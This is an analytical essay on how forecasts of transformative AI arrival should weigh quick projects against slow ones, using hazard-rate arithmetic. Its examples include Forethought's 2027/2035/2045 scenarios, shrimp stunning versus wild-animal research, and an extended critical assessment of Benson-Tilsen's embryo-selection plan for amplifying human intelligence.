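People also cannot make up later for missing the early deadline. Suppose TAI is equally likely to arrive in ten years or in twenty, and 500 people can prepare for it. If they split equally between the two cases for the first decade and TAI has not arrived, all 500 can then work on the later case, which would receive three times as much work as the early one. To give the two cases equal effort, everyone would have to spend the first decade on the early one.

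This is a good argument against starting now on work that could be done in the second decade. It hardly applies to a programme that needs the full twenty years, because one begun in year ten would not finish in time. The planner can tell which kind a programme is by using the earlier distinction between work that AI can speed up and steps with a fixed length.

In *Proposal for "Timelines to what"*, tlevin considers someone choosing between an entry-level policy job and a two-year master's degree that starts in January 2027. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference. If TAI is assumed to arrive exactly at the end of 2033, the two choices are equally valuable, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years of work that is 40% more effective.

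tlevin then replaces the date of TAI with the years in which people will make the important decisions about it. Greenblatt had put 15% of that importance before 2029, 25% in the next four years, 20% in the four after that, and 40% after 2036. On these figures the student gives up 15 points by studying and gains 18 afterwards, so the degree is slightly better.

Adding leverage reverses the answer. tlevin triples the importance of the years before 2029 and cuts that of the years after 2036 to a third, which changes the four shares to 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The student now gives up 44 points to gain about 17.

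The multipliers come from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin says they may be totally wrong. They don't need to be accurate for this student, because the degree is the worse choice even if work before 2029 has only 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years.

The multipliers matter more for longer plans. On the original shares, work on AI that helps only if the important decisions come after 2036 has to be 2.5 times as good as work that helps whenever they come. With tlevin's leverage, it has to be nearly eight times as good. Some safety researchers would apply an even larger penalty, which they guess is threefold to tenfold for each decade of delay, before counting the chance that TAI arrives first. Over twenty years, that compounds to a factor of between 9 and 100, which very few projects could overcome.

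### The case for later timelines

A later deadline leaves more time to raise money, recruit people and gain knowledge. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, says that the effective altruism community has grown by about 10% to 25% a year. If that growth continued, the community's resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

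Such a community can also lose resources. By 2021 donors had committed about $46 billion, but $16.5 billion of it came from people connected with FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed the following year. The note excludes that money from its growth rate.

Growth gives less of an advantage than these figures suggest. If recruiting one person leads to four people by 2035, but the whole field also quadruples, each of the four adds only a quarter as much under Cotton-Barratt's assumption, so together they add only as much as one person does today. Recruiting beats direct work by a wide margin only if the recruits multiply faster than the field, or if the field would not grow without them.

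Better understanding is a separate advantage. Taylor and MacAskill point out that researchers have analysed some plausible dangers in depth only in the last few years, including the use of AI to seize control of a government. In another decade, researchers might find much better ways to prevent these dangers.

Very short timelines may also leave few effective things to do. An organisation cannot usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year, because it has to find projects and train staff. Many people who worry about AI are young and will not hold influential jobs by 2028. Someone who could lead a government department in 2040 may have almost nothing to contribute if everything is decided next year.

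### Forethought's three scenarios

Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates for the full automation of AI research. If it comes by the end of 2027, they expect one of today's leading American companies to achieve it, in a world much like the present one. Governments would have adopted little AI, and no binding international agreement would be in force. AI would then improve very quickly, so one company or government could gain overwhelming power.

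If transformative AI comes by the end of 2035, the United States would probably still lead, though perhaps with different companies. China would have a substantial chance of leading instead. People would have had a decade to get used to AI at least as good as today's. If transformative AI comes by 2045, the two countries would be about equally likely to lead. AI would probably improve more slowly after that point, and people might have time to use large amounts of human-level AI labour to prepare for what came next.

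Forethought separates two ways of having an impact. One is to reduce the risk that AI takes over, and the other is to make the future better if it doesn't, for example by preventing a coup.

Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if the future then goes badly, for example because a dictator seizes power a year later. Taylor and MacAskill therefore separately estimated four probabilities for each date, each assuming success on those above it in the table. They each multiplied their four probabilities to get the value of the future without an AI takeover, on a scale where 0 is a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. The table gives Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second.

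| Condition for a very good future | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| People reflect well and can bargain with each other | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
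| Value of the future, as published | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

The future is therefore worth about 30% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one by Taylor's figures, and about 50% more by MacAskill's. Its value is lower on the 2027 timeline mainly because a small group could more easily seize power, and lower on the 2045 timeline mainly because authoritarian governments, particularly China's, would have more influence. Taylor's published total for 2045 appears slightly wrong, since her four probabilities multiply to about 0.16, but 2035 is still the best date after the correction.

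Someone who can reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline should focus on the 2027 timeline only if they can reduce the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Taylor and MacAskill think that researchers and policymakers who already know the subject well may meet this condition, because they can start at once and few others can. They advise funders to aim closer to 2035, which leaves time to build organisations that can use the money. For work on improving the future after a takeover has been avoided, they tentatively suggest 2045, because humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover by then.

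These comparisons leave out how likely each date is. Someone who thinks 2027 is three times as likely as 2035 should still concentrate on 2027, unless they could reduce the risk at least twice as much in 2035. Taylor and MacAskill wrote in January 2026, before METR's study of Anthropic led several forecasters to expect automated AI research in 2027. A reader who accepts the new forecasts has more reason to prepare for that date but less time to do so.

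Taylor and MacAskill have little confidence in their numbers. They call several of them "illegible guesses" and say that 2027 might have come out best if they had made the estimates on another day. Their totals for the same date differ by a factor of about four or five, mostly because MacAskill thinks good enough values are much rarer. Their ratios are closer, but this is weak confirmation, since they discussed the same considerations and both assumed that China would gain ground. One reader objected that the note hardly explains that assumption.

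The method is probably the more useful part of the note. A planner who estimates only how much risk a project removes omits the value of removing that risk, which can also depend on the date.

### Slow policy work

The note's policy examples show why a slow project may be worth more in the futures where it has time to finish. Backing a candidate for a state legislature does little for AI policy in 2027, but by 2035 the candidate may have moved on to Congress, and by 2045 to something more senior. Teaching school pupils about AI follows the same pattern, because the pupils will be too young to affect anything for years.

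Building a community of AI safety researchers in China would also take a long time, and China's attitude to safety is more likely to matter on later timelines. Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive lead at 10% on the 2027 timeline, 30% on the 2035 timeline and 50% on the 2045 timeline. If a planner values the project only in futures where China leads, and expects it to be ready in the 2040s, using the 10% figure instead of the 50% one would undervalue it by a factor of five.

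Candidates can lose, and a government can close a research community that it dislikes. The estimate should include these ordinary risks, but they are not reasons to think that a slow project has less leverage than a quick one, because quick projects also fail. A campaign to pass an AI law before 2028 might be in time and still have only a small chance of success.

### Shrimp stunning and wild-animal research

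Two animal welfare projects offer a cleaner comparison, because neither is about AI. One is shrimp stunning, which uses equipment to make farmed shrimp unconscious before slaughter. A farm or processor can start using it fairly soon. The other is the research that Wild Animal Initiative supports, which may need fifteen years or much more before it changes what people do.

One animal advocate who has moved towards quicker work argues that some slow projects are still worth doing. The advocate thinks few people would put the chance that the world stays much the same for ten years below 10%. In that case, a slow project with more than five times the expected value of a quick one should still be the better choice.

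If the slow project succeeds only in an unchanged world, which has a 10% chance, and the quick one is certain to succeed, the slow project's success must be worth ten times as much for the two to have equal expected value. If it were worth only five times as much, the slow project would have half the quick project's expected value.

Requiring the long project to be five times as good can be right if major change could also overtake the quick project. A 10% chance of no major change over ten years equals a constant risk of about 21% a year. At that rate, a three-year project has a 50% chance of finishing first, so a ten-year project has to be five times as good. Five is also enough if the chance of no major change is 20%, and the advocate was treating 10% as a minimum. But wild-animal research needs at least fifteen years, and at the same annual risk it would have to be about sixteen times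 as good as the three-year project.

Most of the forecasts considered earlier imply a hazard below 21% over such a long period. If stunning takes two years to deliver its value, research that takes fifteen years has to be about twice as valuable to match it at a 5% annual hazard, and about four times as valuable at 10%. The advocate guesses that AI has improved quick projects relative to slower ones by a factor of perhaps three or four, which over fifteen years corresponds to an annual hazard of about 7% to 9%.

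Other changes besides AI could also stop the research from being useful. People have to keep funding it, governments have to stay stable and care about the environment, and humans have to keep managing wild places. If there are five such conditions, each with an independent 98% chance of lasting through any given year, the chance that all five last fifteen years is only 22%. This is probably too pessimistic, because the conditions tend to fail together. A war that topples a government may also end its environmental policy and its research grants. If the conditions always failed together, the figure would be 74%.

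The answer therefore depends on how the two projects compared before anyone considered AI. The advocate doesn't think shrimp stunning looked massively worse. Someone who thought the research was one and a half times as good should now choose stunning at either a 5% or a 10% hazard, but someone who thought it was twenty times as good, because wild animals are so numerous, should still choose the research. Few people can defend either number, and the uncertainty favours neither project. But a funder who only slightly preferred the research has good reason to change their mind.

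### Probably making no difference

Some funders would refuse a project with a 5% chance of success even if it had a higher expected value than the alternative. Philosophers call this difference-making risk aversion, because the funder wants to avoid making no difference.

Suppose a campaign to have animals stunned before slaughter will certainly do 1 unit of good, and a research programme has a 5% chance of doing 40 units and a 95% chance of achieving nothing. The research has twice the expected value. A funder who chooses the campaign gives up expected good for the animals to be more confident of having helped. Wanting that confidence may be reasonable, but it doesn't benefit the animals.

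Supporting many slow projects does not protect a funder against TAI arriving early, because all the projects that depend on it arriving late would fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that TAI arrives late enough, and each project has a 50% chance of working if it does. Each project then has a 5% chance of success, but even a hundred of them have only a 10% chance of producing at least one success. If the projects were independent, twenty with the same 5% chance would have a 64% chance. A funder who dislikes the risk of having no successes should support some quick work as well.

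### One person and a whole community

A community can prepare for several timelines at once, but one person has only one career. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests that people at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines and secondary school pupils on longer ones, even if they share the same forecast, because they differ in what they can do by 2028.

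Personal fit can easily outweigh the penalty for slowness. An ecologist who has spent ten years learning to measure stress in wild birds might be five times as useful in that field as in a corporate campaign. At a 5% hazard, that advantage is enough to justify a twenty-year project over a two-year one.

Ord is also considering one person's choice when he guesses that a best option taking five to ten years stays best about half the time. His guess seems reasonable for the ecologist, but perhaps too high for people who work on AI safety. If tlevin's multipliers are roughly right, their option has to make up for lost leverage as well as the chance of being too late. Ord may already have allowed for some of this, since he takes the present neglect of AI safety into account.

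The choice between quick and slow work depends as much on what other people are doing as on the forecast. Suppose a community of 1,000 people gives 80% of its weight to quick work and 20% to slow work, and both have the diminishing returns that Cotton-Barratt assumes. The value of adding one person to either kind of work is then its weight divided by the number of people already doing it. The community does best with 800 people on quick work and 200 on slow work. If 950 are doing quick work and only 50 are doing slow work, the next person adds nearly five times as much by joining the slow work, even though everyone agrees that quick work is more important overall.

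People disagree about which kind of work needs more people. In his essay for Forethought, Ord says that governments and academics prepare too little for an early arrival, but that people already working on AI safety may be betting on one rather than just hedging against it. One commenter replied that people in AI safety hedge badly, because they do too much research on alignment and too little to delay transformative AI, and because reports on other problems rarely cover how anyone would solve them on a short timeline. tlevin isn't sure the field's current division of effort is far wrong. In animal welfare, the advocate of quicker work thinks most funders still give speed little attention, which would make quick projects the neglected ones there.

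Like a community, a large foundation can fund shrimp stunning and also give wild-animal research enough to keep that field open as an option, as long as it doesn't count the option's value twice. A small donor usually does better by checking what large funders already support and giving to whichever good project they have left underfunded.

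## A worked case: human intelligence amplification through reproductive genetics

Benson-Tilsen's plan for reprogenetics is unusually hard to plan. Its main purpose is to reduce the danger from AI, so it has to succeed before dangerous AI arrives. Most of the delay is the time the children take to grow up, which no tool can shorten.

### The proposal

Benson-Tilsen spent about a decade on AI alignment, much of it at MIRI, and concluded that the problem is extremely hard and that more money for it now would achieve little. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to build a case for editing the genes of human embryos, according to Mother Jones (2026). He thinks alignment mainly lacks very good ideas, so the world needs more people who can have them. He calls this human intelligence amplification, or HIA.

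Clinics already offer a weak version of this. They test a couple's IVF embryos and give each one a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then use the scores to choose an embryo. Because they have only a few to choose from, all from the same two people, the choice cannot change intelligence very much.

The strong version, which nobody can do yet, would probably start with eggs or sperm grown from stem cells, a technique called in vitro gametogenesis. Scientists would then select or edit genomes over several rounds in the laboratory, before any pregnancy. Benson-Tilsen would like parents to have the option of a child with an expected IQ of about 175. That is five standard deviations above the average, a level that fewer than one person in a million reaches.

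The children then have to grow up. Benson-Tilsen allows 15 to 20 years for this, noting that the mathematician John von Neumann was making important contributions by about age twenty. One critic of his *New cause area* (2026), which proposed the idea to the effective altruism movement, allows 20 to 25. Even a child conceived today could hardly help before the 2040s, so Benson-Tilsen concedes that the work is almost useless if AGI arrives within fifteen years. He doubts that it will, because he thinks AI research still lacks some deep ideas, but his main calculation doesn't rely on those doubts.

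### What ten years are worth

In his *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen supposes that the world would become safe from AGI in year 50 without extra effort, and in year 40 with it. The effort makes a difference only if AGI arrives between those two years. If it arrives earlier, both versions are too late, and if it arrives later, both are in time. The reduction in risk is therefore S(40) − S(50):

- at a 5% annual hazard, 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.129 − 0.077, or about 5 percentage points
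- at a 10% annual hazard, 0.9⁴⁰ − 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.015 − 0.005, or about 1 percentage point

The second figure is surprisingly large for a forecast that gives AGI an even chance of arriving within seven years. If the alternative is extinction, a single percentage point is equivalent to preventing 80 million deaths among the eight billion people alive.

His 2022 model, in *The benefit of intervening sooner*, handles the uncertainty about when the plan would succeed. Let s₁ be the year in which the method becomes available with extra effort, s₂ the year without it, and f(t) the probability density of success t years after that. Then:

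Benefit = ∫ f(t) × [S(s₁ + t) − S(s₂ + t)] dt

This is the same subtraction as before, averaged over all possible dates of success. He assumes that amplified people cannot solve alignment in the first twenty years after the method appears, and that they then work through ten successive stages of research, each taking two years on average.

At a constant hazard, if the method existed today, there would be a 36% chance of getting through the first twenty years without AGI. Each research stage then has about a 91% chance of finishing before AGI arrives, so all ten have about a 38% chance. Multiplying the two gives 13.5%. S(10) − S(20) is 24%, so having the method in year 10 instead of year 20 is worth 13.5% × 24%, or about 3.2 percentage points, the same as Benson-Tilsen's own figure. Having it in year 5 instead of year 15 is worth 4.2 points.

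The year-40 example also seems optimistic under the model, because success comes on average forty years after the method appears. Success would be expected in year 40 only if the method already existed.

### Testing the figure

Benson-Tilsen says his model's results need scaling down, because the model assumes that AGI destroys the world unless the plan succeeds and that amplified people will eventually solve the problem. If AGI would instead be fatal in half of the futures where it arrives between years 40 and 50, and the programme has a 20% chance of working, the 5 points become about 0.5.

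The 20% is only an illustration, but it has to account for six steps. Scientists have to develop the method, governments have to allow it, and enough parents have to use it. Some of the children then have to choose this problem and solve it, and nobody else can have solved it first. If each step had a 75% chance, the chance of all six would be about 18%.

The figure also assumes that the extra effort brings success ten years sooner. If it brings success only one year sooner, the benefit is about 0.06 points when success moves from year 41 to year 40, and 0.04 points when it moves from year 50 to year 49.

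The shape of the forecast also matters. The last column of the table below shows the value of succeeding in year 40 instead of year 50, before any scaling down.

| Forecast for AGI | Chance it has not arrived by year 40 | Value of gaining ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 45% | 8.2 points |
| 5% a year | 13% | 5.2 points |
| 10% a year | 1.5% | 1.0 point |
| 2% or 20% a year, equally likely | 22% | 4.1 points |
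| 60% within four years, then 3% a year | 13% | 3.5 points |
| 90% within twenty years, then 3% a year | 5% | 1.4 points |

The case can hold even if the risk is high in the next few years, provided it falls afterwards. Under a forecast of a 60% chance of AGI within four years, the value is still 3.5 points if the hazard then falls to 3%, but only about 0.01 points if the hazard stays at its initial level. The last row uses a forecast of a 90% chance of AGI within twenty years, which still leaves 1.4 points, or about 0.14 after the same scaling down.

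The programme also has little benefit when the hazard is very low, because there is little danger to prevent. The benefit of finishing in year 40 instead of year 50 is greatest at a hazard of about 2.2% a year. Mother Jones reports that Benson-Tilsen puts the odds of AGI turning against humanity by 2050 at around 20%, or a little under 1% a year. At that rate, finishing ten years sooner is worth about 6 percentage points, so his case is not much stronger on his own forecast than at the 5% hazard he uses to persuade others.

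Introducing an interview with Benson-Tilsen, *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), the podcast host Liron Shapira called the plan "one of the few genuinely viable alignment solutions" but asked whether the babies could arrive fast enough. On most of the forecasts in the table they probably could not, so the case for the plan depends on the minority of futures in which they do.

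### How many years money can gain

Benson-Tilsen argues that human intelligence amplification is neglected, since a newcomer might be the third person working to speed it up, compared with the 3,000th working on AI safety or the 300th on AI regulation. People who separately conclude that AI work is more important all choose AI, and nobody checks whether the smaller field has been left with almost nothing. This argument is a good reason to look at the field, and it could be right even if AI work is more important overall.

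But related work has attracted a lot of private money. Center for Genetics and Society's *Tech Titans Investing Millions to Create Genetically Engineered Babies* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sam Altman, Brian Armstrong, Peter Thiel and Alexis Ohanian are funding embryo-editing research and companies that sell polygenic screening. One such company, Nucleus Genomics, covered New York subway stations with advertisements in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025). American scientists have also edited human embryos, not meant for pregnancy, with a more precise technique than the one used for the first gene-edited babies (Dattaro, 2026, *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*).

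Much of this money goes to screening or single edits, so it may do little for the strong version, although the techniques overlap. Benson-Tilsen himself argues that reprogenetics has strong momentum, because geneticists and stem-cell biologists are advancing its component parts for their own reasons, and parents want healthy children whatever happens with AI. That momentum makes the programme more likely to work, but also means more of it would happen without the funder. A funder cannot assume both that the field is moving quickly on its own and that a grant will bring success forward by ten years.

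One rough guess is that $200 million to $1 billion might produce the strong method within five to ten years. It comes from a reply in the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen's list of ways the plan could backfire. If a funder spends $500 million and gains ten years, the scaled-down benefit is a 0.5-point reduction in extinction risk, at a cost of about $1 billion per percentage point. If the money gains only one year, because others would have paid for most of the work anyway, each point costs about $8 billion.

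### What a pause is for

Benson-Tilsen ranks a halt to AGI research above his own project, but he thinks a halt would only buy time. He divides AGI research into "Red" work, which scales up proven ideas in very large training runs, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ones. Inspectors can find a data centre by its chips and electricity use, but they would have much more trouble finding a few theorists with ordinary computers. He therefore expects some research to evade any ban eventually, and he thinks people who have made no progress on a lasting solution by then will have wasted the pause.

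The arithmetic supports him if the ban is temporary. Suppose a ban holds the hazard at 1% a year for thirty years, after which it returns to 5%. The chance that AGI has not arrived is then 44% in year 40 and 27% in year 50, so finishing ten years sooner adds about 18 percentage points before scaling down, compared with 5 without the ban. The gain is larger because the ban makes it much more likely that AGI has not arrived by year 30, and once the hazard rises again, it matters a lot whether the solution is ready soon afterwards. If the ban held the hazard at 1% for all fifty years, finishing ten years sooner would add only about 6 points.

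He also argues that when there is only one long-term solution, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as making the pause a year longer, because either way the solution gains a year relative to AGI. This is correct if the work continues at full speed during the pause. But a longer pause also gives time to alignment researchers, governments and everyone with a different solution, so if the two cost the same, the funder should choose the longer pause.

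He shows that a pause needs some slow work alongside it, but not that the work has to be reprogenetics. MIRI's older research on agent foundations might also serve. The company pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, which is too short for a project that depends on children growing up.

### Children or adults

Some people who agree that the world needs more intelligent researchers would rather start with adults. Adults don't have to grow up first, may already know the subject, and can consent. One commenter on the *FAQ* recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, also thinks alignment is too hard for people as they are, but expects the answer to be gene therapy for adult volunteers because babies take too long to grow up.

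If an adult method and a germline method needed the same time in the laboratory, the adult method would be 2.8 times as valuable at a 5% annual hazard and about eight times as valuable at 10%, because it skips a twenty-year childhood. The germline method would have to be that many times as likely to work to be equally valuable.

Benson-Tilsen thinks it may be, and that the adult method would also take much longer to develop. Researchers can learn which variants matter for germline work by comparing people who are already alive, but to test an adult treatment they would have to try it and wait perhaps a year for a single data point. Animal tests could show whether the treatment was safe but not whether it improved human reasoning. The adult brain has also lost much of its early flexibility, and getting drugs, cells or electrodes into it on a large scale is hard. He expects a long series of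 experiments, each taking months or years, so an adult method might itself take decades.

These are good reasons to doubt that adult methods are quick, but they do not establish which route is faster. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* compares the options in a table, but Benson-Tilsen stresses repeatedly that he made up the numbers. He says he would probably leave reprogenetics for an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project if one existed. Funding some early research on both routes is sensible, since a few adult experiments could show whether any approach deserves more funding.

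Another commenter suggested a much cheaper way to raise intelligence. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that works to remove lead from products such as paint, can supposedly gain an IQ point for less than a dollar. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would be excellent if true, but his plan needs more people at the very top of the intelligence range, and removing lead brings no further gains once the lead is gone. The charity is probably the better choice for a funder who wants people in general to think better.

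### The motive to build AGI

Benson-Tilsen hopes the plan might help before any of the children grow up. AI companies justify their work by promising cures and abundance. If people had a credible way to get these from more capable humans, they might see less reason to risk AGI. He presumes this effect would be small.

A critic of *New cause area* thinks intelligence amplification would do almost nothing to discourage people from building AGI. The critic argues that people build AGI because they believe they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper, easier to control and ready much sooner than a generation of brilliant children. Investors' behavior seems to support this, as Altman has put money into embryo editing and still runs OpenAI. That is weak evidence about how the public would react to a proven method, but a planner should give this benefit little weight.

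The plan could also make AGI come sooner. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2025) explains that he assumed more intelligence was good until several people asked him whether the new geniuses might build AGI. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists possible harms. The search for new AGI ideas depends heavily on very clever people, so it might gain more from them than most fields would. AGI research also offers more useful experiments than alignment, is easier to divide among many researchers, and has more money and prestige.

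A commenter there argued that high intelligence may do little for strategic judgement, since millions of people alive today have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on the risk from AI. Benson-Tilsen replies that humanity lacks people who are both wise and very intelligent, and that a larger group of very intelligent people would include more who happen to be wise.

His answer is plausible, but the larger group would also include more people who are both brilliant and reckless. If the programme has a 20% chance of helping and a 10% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit falls by half. If the two chances are equal, the expected benefit is zero, however many years the money gains.

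### Safety and unforeseen effects

Hank Greely, a bioethicist at Stanford, objects to the technology industry's approach to reproductive genetics. He told NPR in *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025), "When you talk about reproduction, the things you are breaking are babies." In Paul Froelich: Uncensored's *The Billionaire Broligarchs Want to Live Forever* (2026), he says that nobody can edit genes for intelligence and that a single mistake could be catastrophic.

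Benson-Tilsen agrees that current editing tools are unsafe. He is more interested in selecting whole chromosomes, or in repeated rounds of selection among cells. Selection avoids some of the dangers of cutting DNA, but it needs lab-made eggs and sperm that are as sound as natural ones. His example of what can go wrong when cells are not in the right state is the early cloning of pets, in which most of the hundreds of embryos failed and many of the animals born were badly ill or soon died.

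The other scientific doubt is whether the genetic effects keep adding up. Each known variant changes intelligence very slightly, so the plan is to combine many of them. A commenter on the *FAQ* warned that the combination could have side effects that nobody would discover for decades. Benson-Tilsen replies that comparisons between siblings support the scores, and that the effects add up linearly out to about two standard deviations from the average. He also cites data in which people with higher IQs have lower rates of most mental illnesses but a slightly higher rate of autism.

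But he is aiming for five standard deviations. He lists the effects of pushing a score that far among the open questions, and he is investigating them. People this intelligent exist, which suggests that the level itself is survivable, but their intelligence did not come from a laboratory procedure that optimised one score.

The answer affects the timetable as well as the ethics. Benson-Tilsen thinks developers can probably do without a full trial, because the experiment has already happened naturally in billions of people. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* expects regulators to wait until a lightly modified generation has reached adulthood in good health before allowing larger changes, and guesses that the whole process would take about fifty years. Waiting for a trial generation to grow up would delay success from year 40 to year 60, or from year 50 to year 70 in the slower version.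 At a 5% annual hazard, gaining ten years would then be worth 1.8 percentage points instead of 5.2.

### The history of eugenics

In the early twentieth century, governments that wanted to improve the population sterilised people they considered unfit, and the Nazis went on to murder them. Many of the bioethicists NPR interviewed regard the new movement as today's version of eugenics. The Center for Genetics and Society (2026), which opposes heritable editing, says that efforts to normalise it are especially dangerous while billionaires are trying to profit from it.

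Benson-Tilsen distinguishes eugenics, in which an authority decides which traits are good and puts society before the child, from what he calls genomic emancipation, in which parents choose for their own child. He wants rules against coercion, independent checks on companies' claims, and technology that everyone can afford. A critic answered that voters or dictators, not the inventors, will decide how people use the technology. Benson-Tilsen accepts that parents could come under social pressure and that an authoritarian state might want more obedient children, but he doesn't think these dangers are likely and serious enough to outweigh the benefits.

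A funder motivated by AI wants these children to exist because humanity needs them to solve a problem, which comes close to putting society before the child. Benson-Tilsen recognises this and argues that society should judge reprogenetics mostly by whether it is good for the children, leaving AI aside. Undark (2026) reported that people at a gathering held by his organisation wanted both to spare children from disease and to make them smarter and stronger.

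If the programme has to be justified without AI, the funder should be willing to pay for it even if no child ever works on alignment. The same requirement rules out pressing parents to use it or steering the children into a career.

Public opposition is also a practical problem. Benson-Tilsen puts support for using reproductive genetics at roughly 45% for preventing disease and 30% for raising intelligence. A commenter says that professional societies want a ten-year moratorium on germline modification. Benson-Tilsen replies that rules about editing may not cover selection. If they do, a moratorium could delay the programme by ten years, which is as much time as the funder hopes to gain.

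### Assessment

| Step | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Deadline | The first AGI that people cannot control. This probably comes soon after the full automation of AI research, and before AI has changed much of ordinary life. |
| Survival | About a 13% chance of reaching year 40 first at a 5% hazard. For a grant that speeds the work up, what counts is the chance that AGI arrives during the years gained. |
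| Interim results | Lower risks of disease, and perhaps treatments for infertility, with parents as the users. No direct help with AI before the 2040s. |
| Hand-off | Genetic data and stem-cell methods could help a later AI improve medicine. They cannot rescue the original purpose, because people need protection before AGI arrives. |
| Timing | Start the slow biological and safety studies now and leave heavy data analysis for better tools. Any delay in the first births delays everything after them. |
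| First stage | Two or three years of outside review of the technical plan, independent tests of polygenic scores, and animal studies of laboratory-grown eggs and sperm. Stop if the steps look unsafe or if others are already paying for them. |
| Alternatives | Work towards a lasting ban, alignment research, and early studies of adult methods, all measured by the same reduction in risk. |

Given these judgements, the first stage is worth considering only for a funder who both would support the medical work anyway and thinks that having more highly intelligent people would, on balance, make AI safer. The case for the full programme is much weaker at present.

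For a funder who accepts both points, the decision depends mostly on how many years the funding would gain. The value of gaining ten years varies by a factor of eight across the forecasts with a constant hazard between 2% and 10%. The number of years gained could easily vary by more than that, and there is less evidence about it; Benson-Tilsen's example assumes ten.

Suppose the funder could lower the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points by spending the $500 million on other AI work. With the 5% hazard and the same scaling down, spending it on reprogenetics would have to bring success forward from year 50 by about four and a half years to match that. Applicants should therefore have to name the laboratory steps held up by a lack of money, and show who would otherwise pay for each one, and when.
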